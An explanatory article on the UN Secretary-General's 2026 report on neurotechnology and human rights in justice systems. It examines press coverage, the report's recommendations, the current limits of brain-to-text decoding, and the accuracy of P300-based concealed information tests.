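# The UN Secretary-General's 2026 warning on neurotechnology and human rights

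## The Secretary-General's report and the terms it uses

In 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a report titled *Human rights in the administration of justice*. It concerns the rights of people on whom police, courts and prisons might use neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that measure, analyse, predict or alter the activity of the nervous system. Guterres asks governments to prohibit compulsory and coercive uses of neurotechnology and to give brain data the highest level of legal protection, but his recommendations are not binding.

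The report, numbered A/81/351 and dated 27 August 2026, was issued for the General Assembly's eighty-first session. The New York Times reported on it on 8 October, and Klawans (2026), in The Week's *The UN warns about 'mind-reading' technology*, credits the newspaper with publishing it first. On 15 October Claudia Fuentes Julio, the UN's Assistant Secretary-General for Human Rights, presented the report to the Third Committee, where member states debate social and human rights questions. The UN's own news story, republished by Global Issues as *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), reports that she warned of risks to privacy, freedom of thought, fair trials and protection from ill-treatment, above all for marginalised groups. By early November Connected Minds (2026), a Canadian research programme, had described "worldwide interest" in the report in *Advancing Neurotechnology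 Through Responsible, Human-Centred Innovation*.

### The key sentence and its headlines

The report's conclusions open with the line that most coverage picked up, that neurotechnology "raises profound human rights challenges when applied to the administration of justice". According to the trade news site Inside BCI (2026), Guterres then says that the spread of the technology from clinics into investigations, courts and prisons brings significant risks alongside potential benefits. Without the quotation's last seven words, which limit it to the justice system, he would appear to condemn a field that includes hearing implants and treatments for Parkinson's disease.

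Some newsrooms did leave them out. The Week put "mind-reading" in its headline, and a line below it said without qualification that neurotechnology creates "profound human rights challenges". Klawans quotes the full sentence further down and tells readers that their inner thoughts are "mostly safe for now". He then discusses military uses of brain-computer interfaces (devices that turn brain signals into commands for a machine), a separate concern the UN raised in 2024. Yuri Medvedev's (2026) article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *UN: The Spread of Neurotechnology Creates Risks for Freedom of Thought*, does not mention police or courts in its headline. He turns to law enforcement in the fourth paragraph, where he cautions that even the best systems make mistakes and that their output is not direct proof of what someone thinks or intends, or of whether a witness is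 truthful.

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan went further in its headline, *Neurotechnologies: Will Human Thoughts Be Laid Bare?* (2026), but the article is more cautious and explains that scientists cannot read thoughts the way one reads a written page. It also says that Guterres asks states to treat *thoughts* as highly sensitive personal data, but he actually asks them to protect neural data. The difference matters because someone has to infer a thought from neural data, such as a recording of voltages on the scalp, and the inference can be wrong.

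The mind-reading angle in news coverage has a basis in Guterres's own words. He wants a ban on the coercive use of decoding applications "that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories". The word "claim" covers applications that cannot do so, and a sentence that Global Issues quotes from the report helps explain why they concern him. Guterres objects to treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness" because doing so could undermine how we value one another as human beings. On this view, an official with a machine that can read minds is a danger, but so is one who trusts a machine that cannot. Headlines about mind-reading convey only the first danger, which is the more distant one.

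The UN's press office also stretched the report's claims somewhat. Its story opens with a gaming headset or wellness gadget whose recordings could one day be used as evidence against the wearer in court. The report does warn that this may happen and, according to Inside BCI, cites outside research for the warning.

### Where the report came from

The General Assembly regularly adopts resolutions on human rights in the administration of justice, in which it asks the Secretary-General for a report. The two successive reports of 2024 and 2026 therefore have the same title, which does not mention the brain.

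The earlier report, the UN Secretary-General's *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/79/296, 2024), spends most of its twenty pages on artificial intelligence and other digital tools, such as software that forecasts crime, hearings by video link, electronic ankle tags and surveillance in prisons. Neurotechnology gets three paragraphs near the end. Guterres wrote that most of the applications proposed for criminal justice were "extremely problematic from a human rights perspective". He gave three examples of research under way: lie detection from brain signals, "memory recovery" to retrieve what an eyewitness saw, and estimates of whether an offender will offend again. He also noted that no common set of rules governed the technology outside medicine. The section did not cover how well any of these methods worked or which right each of them threatened.

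Four months later, on 17 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/172, *Human rights in the administration of justice* (2024), which requested a further report. According to Inside BCI's summary, the Assembly wanted to know how neurotechnology "and other emerging technologies" might be used in justice systems, what was new in the field, what could go wrong and which safeguards states would need. The 2026 report focuses on neurotechnology throughout.

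The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) gathered the evidence for Guterres's report and invited outside submissions. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Call for input* (2026) gives the deadline as 9 March 2026, and the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Call for Input, OHCHR* records that the invitation covered both civil and criminal justice. The University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler's research on neuroscientific evidence in law* describes a passage in the report on Canada, where judges have considered such evidence in criminal trials and in civil disputes, including decisions about the end of life, without treating it as decisive. Much of the brain evidence that judges already see has nothing to do with interrogation.

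Guterres was interested in neurotechnology before the Assembly's request. In *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 programme for the UN, he suggested that states consider updating or clarifying how human rights standards apply to new technologies, including neurotechnology. On its *Advocacy* page, the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain and mind, credits a meeting with Guterres for his decision to make neurotechnology a human rights priority. The foundation is describing its own influence, so it may be overstating it.

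The UN also has a broader study of the same technology, *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024), by the Advisory Committee of the Human Rights Council, a panel of independent experts. Its full title includes the phrase "all human rights". The study is a better starting point for the UN's view of neurotechnology in general, because the 2026 report covers only one field of use.

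### Four terms

The UN's definition of neurotechnology has changed slightly. In 2024 Guterres used one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It covers devices and procedures that access, monitor, investigate, assess, manipulate or emulate the structure and function of a person's neural systems. According to Global Issues, the 2026 definition covers measuring, monitoring, analysing, predicting or modulating the nervous system. "Predicting" is new, although the examples given in 2024 already included forecasts of reoffending. Both definitions are broad enough to include an implant that calms a tremor and a headset that is supposed to detect lies, and neither distinguishes between the two. That distinction has to come from who uses the device, on whom, and for what purpose, which is one more reason to keep the limiting clause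 attached to the key sentence.

*Neural data* means qualitative and quantitative data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system. It includes a hospital scan of a tumour and the raw trace from a meditation headband. It is less clear whether it includes the conclusions that software draws from a trace, such as that a man recognises a knife. That conclusion is about what he knows, so a company or a police force might argue that it is no longer data about his nervous system. Al Bayan asks whether the law needs a special status for such inferences as well as for the signal. A rule that covered only the signal would leave the conclusions, which reveal more, unprotected.

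*Administration of justice* is the UN's term for the work of police, prosecutors, courts, prisons and probation services. It includes civil proceedings, and the Secretary-General's 2024 report also applies it to predictive policing, pretrial detention and the electronic tagging of people on probation.

The *Covenant* is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most states. Unlike a Secretary-General's report, it creates legal obligations, so nearly every argument in this area relies on one of its articles. The 2024 report lists those that bear most directly on justice: article 2 on non-discrimination and remedies, article 6 on life, article 7 on torture and ill-treatment, article 9 on liberty and article 14 on fair trial. It adds four that digital technology may affect: article 17 on privacy, article 19 on expression, article 21 on peaceful assembly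 and article 22 on association.

That list omits article 18, on freedom of thought. The omission was understandable in 2024, because the subject was mostly software, and software that ranks defendants by risk does not interfere with anyone's thoughts. Two years later, Fuentes Julio named freedom of thought among the main rights at risk, and Guterres wants courts to reject neural data obtained by violating it. States may restrict privacy for good reasons, as when a judge signs a search warrant, but article 18 allows no exceptions to the freedom to hold thoughts. The legal protection of a brain recording therefore depends largely on which of the two rights covers it.

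### How the devices work

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. A single neuron's current is far too weak to register there, but when very large numbers of neighbouring neurons are active in step, their combined currents produce a few millionths of a volt at the skin, which an amplifier can detect. EEG can time this activity to within thousandths of a second but locates it poorly, because the skull smears the signal. A blink or a clenched jaw also produces a larger voltage than most of what the researcher is looking for, so experimenters usually present the same kind of word or picture many times and average the traces to cancel out the noise. EEG is cheap and portable, which explains why it is found both in shops and in police work, including the BEOS test that Indian police have used since the 2000s.

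Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen rather than electrical activity. Busy neurons draw in more oxygen-rich blood, which behaves differently in a magnetic field from blood without oxygen. A scanner can therefore map what Being Patient's *How AI Is Being Trained to Read People's Minds* calls "changes in local blood flow" that go with changes in neural activity. The map is accurate to within a few millimetres, so each point on it still averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. It also lags behind the brain. The neuroscientist Marcel van Gerven told IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, that brain activity could take six seconds to show up as a change in blood oxygen. The person has to lie still inside a very large magnet, so someone who does not want to cooperate can spoil the scan by moving their head.

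Implanted electrodes record from inside the skull. A surgeon places them on the surface of the brain or pushes fine needles a millimetre or two into it, where they can register the firing of single neurons. This gives by far the clearest signal. Medvedev mentions the main use, which is to let people with paralysis operate computers and communication aids. Software learns which patterns of firing go with which intended movement. Because implanting electrodes requires brain surgery, it is hard to imagine a police force ordering it to question a suspect. But a patient who already has an implant may become a suspect or a witness, and recordings of unusually high quality may already exist.

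Brain stimulation, by contrast, changes brain activity. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver regular electrical pulses to a small region, most often to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which sets off a current in the tissue beneath, and doctors use it to treat depression. Weaker devices pass a small direct current between two pads on the scalp, and their effects vary considerably from person to person. The UN calls all of these neuromodulation. In *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights*, a working paper on the responsible use of neurotechnology, Ligthart and Istace (2025) expect clinical use to grow. They name criminal justice among the fields outside medicine where some of these technologies have been used or may be used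 in the future.

Recording methods produce correlations. The Geneva Academy's *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2026) carefully describes imaging methods as detecting patterns "associated with" thoughts, emotions and decisions, and says they could be used for lie detection. A pattern that tends to appear when people recognise a face may also appear for other reasons, and the device cannot distinguish between them. Al Bayan gives the example of a suspect whose brain responds to a picture of the crime scene because he saw the place on the news.

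### The recommendations

Inside BCI counts ten recommendations to member states, with no timetable for any of them. Seven of them ask states to do the following:

- Prohibit the compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the administration of justice.
- Prohibit its use for torture, ill-treatment or social control, and keep neural data from such abuse out of all proceedings.
- Require free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable consent for any use in justice settings.
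- Subject brain-based evidence to independent scientific review before a court admits it.
- Recognise neural data as highly sensitive personal data, with clear limits on its collection, sale, storage and reuse.
- Set up regulatory frameworks that cover companies' development of the technology as well as its use in justice systems.
- Urge neurotechnology companies to carry out human rights due diligence.

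The ban in the first item names five uses: neuromodulation, lie detection from brain signals, predictions about a person, decoding that is supposed to reveal memories, intentions or thoughts, and "arbitrary or unlawful cognitive surveillance and monitoring". Only the last has a qualifier, which seems deliberate. "Arbitrary or unlawful" is the wording of article 17 of the Covenant, which lets states interfere with privacy where they have a lawful and proportionate reason. Read literally, the recommendation does not ban cognitive monitoring that is neither arbitrary nor unlawful. A prison service that wanted to track inmates' alertness could cite that wording in its defence.

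The third item allows neurotechnology to be used in justice with consent, so the first is not a complete ban. Guterres would require full disclosure of the risks, an independent lawyer of the person's own choosing, and a way to obtain redress. Because police stations and prisons are coercive places, he also wants any claim that a person consented to meet the highest standard of proof. A suspect who asks for a brain test in the hope of clearing his name could presumably still have one. The ban's practical reach depends on how many people in custody could meet that standard. If almost nobody can, the consent rule comes close to prohibiting the technology altogether.

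Under the rule on evidence, reviewers should examine validity, reliability and reproducibility, as well as whether a method suits "the context and population concerned". Suitability is probably the hardest requirement to satisfy. Laboratory volunteers are relaxed and face little consequence if the machine is wrong, so a good error rate among them is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a frightened suspect or someone with a brain injury. The exclusion rule in the second item bars neural data that comes from torture or ill-treatment, or from a violation of freedom of thought and opinion. Inside BCI does not list a breach of privacy alone among the grounds, so a recording that police took from a company's server without proper authority might fall outside the rule unless a court also found an intrusion into thought.

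On neural data, the report goes beyond police stations and prisons. Its limits on sale and reuse would also apply to a company selling brain-recording headbands to people with no connection to the justice system. So would its call for due diligence, which in UN usage means that a business looks for harm its products may do to people's rights, acts to prevent it and accounts publicly for the result. Editors who dropped the clause about the administration of justice had some excuse in this part of the text. Guterres goes this far because state authorities may ask for a commercial database of brain recordings once it exists.

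## What brain decoding can infer about thoughts

Brain decoding uses a trained statistical model to infer what a person perceives, says or imagines from recorded brain activity. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, November 2026), a paper from the company Uploading Inc., reports that its system placed the right word among its ten best guesses 64% of the time, 17 percentage points better than an earlier system. This is a large gain for recordings made outside the skull, where the signal is weak. But the system ranked words from a list of candidates, which an investigator trying to learn what a suspect is thinking would not have.

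### How a decoder turns a recording into a sentence

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, describe a simple decoder. Their main volunteer had listened to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, a helmet of sensors that picks up the tiny magnetic fields of active neurons. The skull hardly distorts these fields, so the signal is sharper than EEG's. The researchers knew which words the volunteer had heard and when each one began, so they could cut the recording into three-second pieces and label each piece with its word.

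They then trained a neural network on these pairs. The network converts each piece of recording into a long list of numbers. Training makes that list more similar to the one a language model uses to represent the same word, and less similar to the lists for other words. Given a new recording, the software compares the network's output with every word in a fixed vocabulary and scores each one. It cannot output a word outside that vocabulary, even if the person heard it.

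Scores from one short recording are poor, so the researchers got help from a language model, which estimates how probable a given string of words is. They ranked candidate sentences like this:

score of a sentence = sum of the brain scores of its words + λ × log(probability of the sentence according to the language model)

The number λ sets the weight given to the language model. The test used 100 short sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for water, with a vocabulary of 92 words and five recordings of each word. The word error rate is the number of words an editor would have to change, add or delete to correct the decoded sentence, as a share of the words in the true sentence. It was 74.3% with brain scores alone, 73.8% with the language model alone, and 36.6% with both.

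The brain recordings and the language model were each close to useless alone, but together they got most words right. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the recordings with noise, the error rate rose to 97.1%, so the recordings did contribute information. But much of what makes the output look like a sentence comes from the language model, whether or not the brain signal supports the words. A reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell which words came from the person and which came from the language model.

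The researchers also found that the error rate depended on the short written instruction given to the language model. It was 55.2% with a generic instruction and 36.6% with one that described the patient setting, so telling the software what to expect removed a third of the errors. This is sensible at a bedside, where a patient probably does want something like water. In a police station, the matching instruction would describe the crime, and the software would presumably interpret ambiguous signals as sentences about the crime, which should worry defence lawyers.

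A decoder can even do well on a test without using brain activity. In 2025 d'Ascoli and colleagues published an influential method in which a network processes all the words of a sentence together. Each word is paired with a three-second piece of brain recording. People say several words in that time, so the pieces overlap, and the network can infer from the overlap how long each word lasted. Duration narrows the choice, because "the", for example, is much shorter than most words. Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with an artificial signal that was unrelated to the speech but kept the overlaps. The method still picked the right word from a set of fifty in 22.0% of cases, compared with 22.3% with real recordings. When the network processed each word separately, accuracy on the real recordings dropped to 9.5%.

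Several specialist research groups, working in the open and partly on public data, had already built on the 2025 method by then. A court hearing from one vendor with a secret algorithm would be much less likely to catch such a fault, which is a good argument for the independent scientific review that Guterres wants before courts admit any brain-based evidence.

In their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that a decoder's output may be a choice from a list, a word-for-word transcript or a reconstruction of the meaning, and that each needs a different test. The system that made brain decoding famous, which Tang, LeBel and colleagues published in 2023, reconstructed meaning. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. A language model then proposed possible continuations of a sentence, a model of that volunteer's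 brain predicted the activity each continuation should cause, and the software kept the ones that best matched the scan. The output often caught the gist but rarely the exact words. In one example, a speaker's remark that they did not have a driving licence yet came out as a statement that *she* had not started learning to drive, which is impressive as a summary of a story but gets the person wrong.

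### Four things called mind-reading

Decoders work best on speech or movement that a person is trying to produce. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, June 2026) presents Brain2Qwerty v2, a system from the technology company Meta that reconstructs sentences from the brain activity of people typing them in a MEG scanner. Nine volunteers spent ten hours each in the scanner and typed 22,000 sentences in total. The average word error rate was 39%, and the news site The Decoder reports 22% for the best volunteer. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026), the system needs a room-sized scanner, cannot work in real time and is trained on typing, which the paralysed people it is meant for cannot do.

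*Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment behind the first version, in which 35 skilled typists in Spain memorised sentences of five to eight words and typed them without seeing the letters appear. For each keystroke, the software guessed the character from half a second of brain activity, starting 200 milliseconds before the key went down. A language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia then corrected the guesses. With MEG, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average. An earlier version of the study, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), reports 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Even for the best EEG volunteer, the system got 61% wrong. Much of the usable signal comes from the brain's commands to the fingers.

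Implants do better still. Dolan mentions a 2021 study in which a man with a paralysed hand tried to write letters, and a decoder turned his attempts into text at 90 characters a minute with 94% accuracy. Jayalath and Parker Jones recount that, in the same year, Moses and colleagues decoded a paralysed man's attempted speech from a 50-word vocabulary, with a median word error rate of 25.6%. Both men wanted to communicate, and the decoders replaced the hand or mouth movements this would normally require.

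The next category is **perceived content**, the words a person hears or reads. It includes Yang and Duan's ranking system and the 80-hour listening experiment. For *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) used cheap equipment with 19 dry electrodes to record one person for 49 hours while showing them about 240,000 words, one at a time. The decoder ranked the right word reliably above chance. It kept improving as the data grew, with no sign of levelling off, but each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor. EEG remains far behind MEG here too. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that matched brain recordings to audio, in which the right match was among the top ten at most 70.7% of the time with MEG and 25.7% with EEG. Police have little direct use for decoding perceived content, since they already know what they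 played or showed to a suspect.

**Deliberate inner speech** is closer to what most people mean by a thought. In *„Čtení myšlenek“?* (October 2026), the Czech bloggers Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka described a study of nine patients who imagined saying syllables during brain tumour surgery, while electrodes lay directly on the brain. A model identified the syllable with a median accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The set of syllables was small, and placing the electrodes required opening the skull.

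The most informative experiment on inner speech so far is reported in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with four people with severe paralysis or speech loss who had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them silently said sentences that the researchers showed them, and a decoder turned these into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of the three also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. The researchers trained the decoders on no more than an hour of inner speech, plus data from earlier sessions in which the same people had tried to speak aloud.

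These results are good enough to make inner speech a realistic way for a paralysed person to communicate, but they depend on the person silently saying a particular sentence when asked.

That leaves **unprompted thoughts, memories and intentions**, which are what an interrogator would want. Kunz and colleagues tested whether they could decode these. One participant had to memorise three arrows and then move a joystick in the same directions. Nobody told her to use words, but the researchers expected her to repeat something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could decode all three positions in the sequence above chance. They could not decode a single arrow, which needs no rehearsal, although the hand movement was the same. They also failed when she had to remember a drawn shape made of three lines. So the electrodes seem to have picked up silent words that she had not set out to share.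 The effect was weaker in the other participant who did the task.

In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. The researchers then gave people open-ended tasks, such as thinking of a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when they asked people to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish the sentences because they could not tell whether the words represented what the participants had thought. That was the right decision, and a less scrupulous examiner might have published only the plausible phrases.

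Better electrodes might improve on the gibberish, but Jain explains a harder problem. A decoder learns from pairs of brain activity and known content, and nobody can collect such pairs for a spontaneous inner monologue because nobody else knows what it contained. Asking the person afterwards gives a slow, badly timed record that may be wrong. Testing is difficult for the same reason, since a decoded sentence of spontaneous thought can be checked only against the person's word, which the police don't trust in a criminal case.

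Memories and intentions don't have to take the form of words. Kunz and colleagues note that private thought probably differs between people and may never form definite sentences, in which case it could be difficult or impossible to decode from the motor cortex. They expect that decoding may stay limited to concrete mental strategies such as counting, verbal memory or recalling song lyrics.

### Whether decoding needs a cooperative person

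The practical risk of forced use depends on how much the person has to cooperate, and at present scanners require a great deal of cooperation. The person has to keep still, usually for hours. Metal can ruin a MEG recording, and the first typing study had to discard one participant's data for that reason. The person must also do the task. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers typed, and Kunz and colleagues' participants silently said what was on the screen. A suspect who thought about something else during the task would give the decoder mislabelled training data.

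In 2023, Tang and colleagues tested whether people could resist decoding. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, so it could not be used to read the story from a stranger's scans. The output also got much worse when volunteers silently named animals or told themselves a different story while listening. These volunteers resisted because they were asked to, so the experiment does not show how well a frightened person could resist over many hours, although anyone can learn the technique in a minute.

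Jain adds that even in experiments with willing participants, a researcher cannot verify that the person is producing the inner speech they were asked for. A suspect can therefore refuse without anyone noticing, but if he complies and the decoder fails, he cannot prove that he complied.

The need for cooperation may be a limited safeguard. Decoders now need less training from each person. In 2025 Tang and Huth adapted a decoder built from other people's data to a new person with about an hour of scanning, during which the person could watch silent films instead of listening to stories. Watching and listening also take less effort than typing or silent recitation. A prisoner can refuse to think a sentence, but he will find it harder not to understand speech in his own language. This would give his captors a decoder for things he hears, but nobody has shown that such a decoder can extract private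 thoughts from an unwilling person in a scanner.

Implants raise more concern. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech above chance. A patient may therefore willingly train a device so that she can talk to her family, and the device may then also pick up some words she never meant to say. An interrogator would not have to force her to train the decoder, because she would already have done so in the clinic.

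The researchers also found ways to prevent this. Inner speech produces a weaker version of the pattern for attempted speech, and the two also differ in a component of the signal that reflects the intention to speak. The researchers used recordings of both to train a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, and it still decoded attempted speech as well as before. For people who want to use inner speech, they built a lock that opens when the user silently says a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system identified the keyword with 98.75% accuracy. These safeguards protect users from accidental decoding, but they would not protect them from someone who controls the software and can retrain the decoder or remove the lock.

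The technical need for cooperation doesn't protect people from coercion, because coercion is a way of getting people to cooperate. A prisoner who will lose his parole hearing unless he completes ten hours in a scanner may well complete them. Guterres's demand for free and revocable consent addresses this. A decoder can also do harm even if it doesn't work. Tang and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone could deliberately misinterpret inaccurate output for malicious purposes, and an interrogator could tell a suspect that "the machine has read your mind" as long as the machine looked convincing.

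### From a brain signal to a legal conclusion

In the sentence that Global Issues quotes, Guterres warns against treating brain signals as direct indicators of what someone thinks or intends. He does not argue there that officials who did so would be making a factual mistake, but the experiments show that they would be. Each decoder described above compares a noisy recording with patterns from earlier recordings and picks the best match from the options its makers gave it, so none of them reads a thought directly.

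Indirect evidence can still be good evidence if its error rate is known for the conditions in which police use it. Courts accept breath tests, for example, because people have measured how alcohol in the breath relates to impaired driving. Researchers can measure the error rate for decoding attempted speech and typing because they know what the person was trying to produce. Nobody has measured it for a suspect's unprompted thoughts, and Jain's data problem suggests that this won't change soon.

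Suppose police persuade a man to enter a scanner and question him about a stabbing, and the software prints "I took the knife". To find him guilty on that basis, a court would have to accept several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

Decoding depends on recording the relevant brain activity, so careful researchers try to keep eye movements from affecting the signal. In the typing study, a small square in the middle of the screen turned slightly with each keystroke to keep the typists' eyes in one place. A person under interrogation may look around, swallow and clench their jaw, and these movements could also distort the recording.

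The decoded words have to come from the brain recording, but they may instead come from the language model, an instruction that mentions a stabbing, or an unnoticed shortcut such as word duration. If the software's vocabulary includes "knife" but not "nephew", it may print "knife" as the closest match. To check for these problems, the defence would need the raw data, the scores of the rejected sentences, and the results of running the same software on noise.

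Even a correctly decoded word may not be the man's own thought. Kunz and colleagues found that attempted speech, inner speech, listening and silent reading all produce similar patterns in the motor cortex for the same word. In one participant, they could identify with 92% accuracy which of seven words she was hearing, compared with 80% for words she was trying to say aloud. So the decoder might output "knife" because the detective has just said it.

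If the thought is his own, the court still has to decide what sort of thought it was. "I took the knife" could be a memory, but it could also be the accusation he is thinking about, a scene he imagines because someone described it to him, or the start of "I took the knife out of the drawer to make dinner". The decoded words are the same in each case. People can also remember things that never happened, so even a perfectly decoded memory could be false. Police already use tests that look for signs of recognition or lying. These tests don't decode sentences, but they face a similar problem.

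Finally, brain activity recorded during questioning is evidence of a suspect's state during questioning. To convict him of murder, a court usually has to determine what he did and what he intended when he did it, perhaps a year before the scan. He may have violent thoughts now without having had them then, and having them is not a crime in either case. Even if engineers solve every problem with the recording and the software, a judge or jury would still have to infer his past actions and intentions from the rest of the evidence, as they do now when a suspect describes his thoughts aloud.

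## Brain tests for lies and hidden knowledge

Police who give a suspect a brain test usually want to know whether he is lying, whether he recognises a detail of the crime, or whether he took part in it. These are separate questions. Under good conditions, EEG can often show that a person recognises something, and researchers have measured how often the test is wrong. The evidence that any device can detect lies or participation in a crime is much weaker.

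A strong brain response to a picture of the knife used in a murder doesn't prove that a man is lying or that he took part in the killing. He may never have denied knowing the knife, or he may have forgotten seeing it. The neighbour who found the body, the paramedic and the detective would recognise it too. Even proof that he lied wouldn't show that he took part, since people also lie to the police to protect a brother or hide an affair.

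### The concealed information test

The best-supported method for detecting recognition is the concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken developed around 1960. An examiner shows the suspect several similar items, only one of which comes from the crime. In an example from *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol*, a thief has stolen a diamond necklace, which the examiner mixes with a watch, a bracelet and a brooch. Only the thief has a reason to respond more to the necklace than to the other pieces.

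This makes the test fairer than a standard polygraph examination, in which an innocent person may react simply because the examiner's accusing questions are frightening. Examiners traditionally measured sweating, breathing and heart rate. Many researchers now use the P300, a rise in voltage over the crown of the head that begins about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare and meaningful. According to *Item Roles Explored in a Modified P300-Based CTP Concealed Information Test*, the response is larger when the item is rarer, so examiners mix the crime details with many irrelevant items.

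The best-known commercial version is Brain Fingerprinting, which the American researcher Lawrence Farwell invented. Afzali, Seren-Grace and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP-based technique Brain Fingerprinting*, describe how it works. The examiner prepares three kinds of item:

- *Probes* are details that only someone involved should know. In a test about a car accident, one probe was "fence", which is what the car had hit.
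- *Irrelevants* are equally plausible but wrong, such as "sheep" and "barn".
- *Targets* are true details that the examiner tells everyone beforehand, so that the software has an example of how this person's brain responds to something familiar.

Each item flashes up for 300 milliseconds, and the person presses one button for targets and another for everything else. A full test takes at least 720 presentations. The software then draws 1,000 random samples from the recording and calculates:

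p = share of samples in which the response to probes resembles the response to targets more than the response to irrelevants

If p is at least 90%, the software classifies the person as having the information. If p is 30% or lower, it classifies them as not having it. Anything in between is indeterminate.

The value p measures how consistently the pattern appears within one person's recording, not the probability that the suspect knows about the crime. If his brain responds to "fence" for some other reason, the response will still turn up in most of the samples and p will be high.

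### Accuracy in the laboratory and with offenders

Farwell has reported no wrong classifications in any of his published studies. Farwell, Richardson and Richardson (2013), in *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*, give an error rate of 0% for a study of real events that included several major crimes. But only three of its 20 participants lacked the information being tested for. In a second study in the same paper, of suspects and convicted people, five of the 14 participants lacked it. Even a test that wrongly flagged 30% of innocent people would classify all eight correctly about 6% of the time, so these results provide little evidence about the danger to an innocent suspect.

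Farwell's earlier studies were also small. A table in *Concealed information detection, brain fingerprinting and the P300* lists three experiments with 30 participants in total. In *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012) accused Farwell of misrepresenting the scientific status of his technology. One of these critics, Emanuel Donchin, had run the first Brain Fingerprinting experiments with Farwell, so the criticism did not come from people hostile to the P300.

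Afzali and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand carried out the first independent replication. They leased the equipment from Farwell's company, and he trained their testers, which should have given the method a good chance of working. They tested each participant on an event from that person's own life or from someone else's, and the testers did not know whose event it was.

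Among 28 students who completed the test, the software correctly classified all nine who knew about the event and 18 of the 19 who did not. It wrongly classified the remaining student, with a probability of 95.3%, as knowing about another student's dog disappearing into a whirlpool.

The researchers also recruited 17 men on parole for serious crimes such as homicide, robbery and arson. Three had to give up because they could not stop blinking or sit still enough, and two more never started or did not finish. Of the remaining 12, the software correctly classified both men who knew about the crime in question and six of the ten who did not. It wrongly classified one man as having the information and gave no verdict on three. Afzali and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.7% (11 out of 12), which counts the three indeterminate results as correct. The test gave the right answer for eight of the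 12 men, or 67%.

The wrongly classified man agreed to further tests. The software again wrongly classified him as having knowledge, this time about a robbery. When the researchers tested him on his own crime, which involved a stolen dog, the result was indeterminate. He had cooperated fully and had no trouble keeping still, and the researchers could not explain his results.

A later experiment had better results. Afzali, Jones and colleagues (2023) report in *Classification accuracy of the event-related potentials-based Brain Fingerprinting* that the test was correct for 15 of 16 people tested on their own experiences and 14 of 15 tested on someone else's. Together, the New Zealand studies suggest that the P300 test detects recognition in cooperative people but is sometimes wrong.

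These figures probably overstate how accurate the test would be in police use. Participants supplied the details themselves, so they had evidently noticed and remembered them. The researchers couldn't check the students' stories, so before the recording they showed the knowledgeable participants a list of the probes to confirm that they would recognise them. This also refreshed the participants' memories. A detective would have to guess which details the culprit noticed, and couldn't show him the probes before the test.

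### Why innocent people recognise details and guilty people don't

The test works only if innocent suspects don't know the details of the crime, but they can often learn them. They may have seen the crime scene on the news, heard about the stolen wallet from a detective in an earlier interview, or heard a relative of the victim describe the scene. If police test several people from the same village, gossip could make all of them test positive.

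Police can reduce this problem by keeping some details secret and recording every interview, so that a court can check what the suspect heard, but they have to plan for it early. Farwell's standards require at least three secret details as probes, and the New Zealand team used six, so a leak to the press can leave too few for a test. An innocent person may also find a secret detail meaningful by coincidence, perhaps because his sister drives the same model of car. Two of the students and parolees in the New Zealand studies tested falsely positive in 2022 although neither had heard about the events, so even perfect secrecy would not have prevented those errors.

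Memory failure produces the opposite mistake. A culprit who was drunk or in a hurry may not have noticed the colour of the carpet. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, had 20 volunteers carry out a mock crime and tested them a week later. How deeply the volunteers had processed a detail affected their sweating responses more than their P300. This favours the brain measure, but a police test may take place a year after the crime, and the P300 cannot reveal a detail the culprit never took in.

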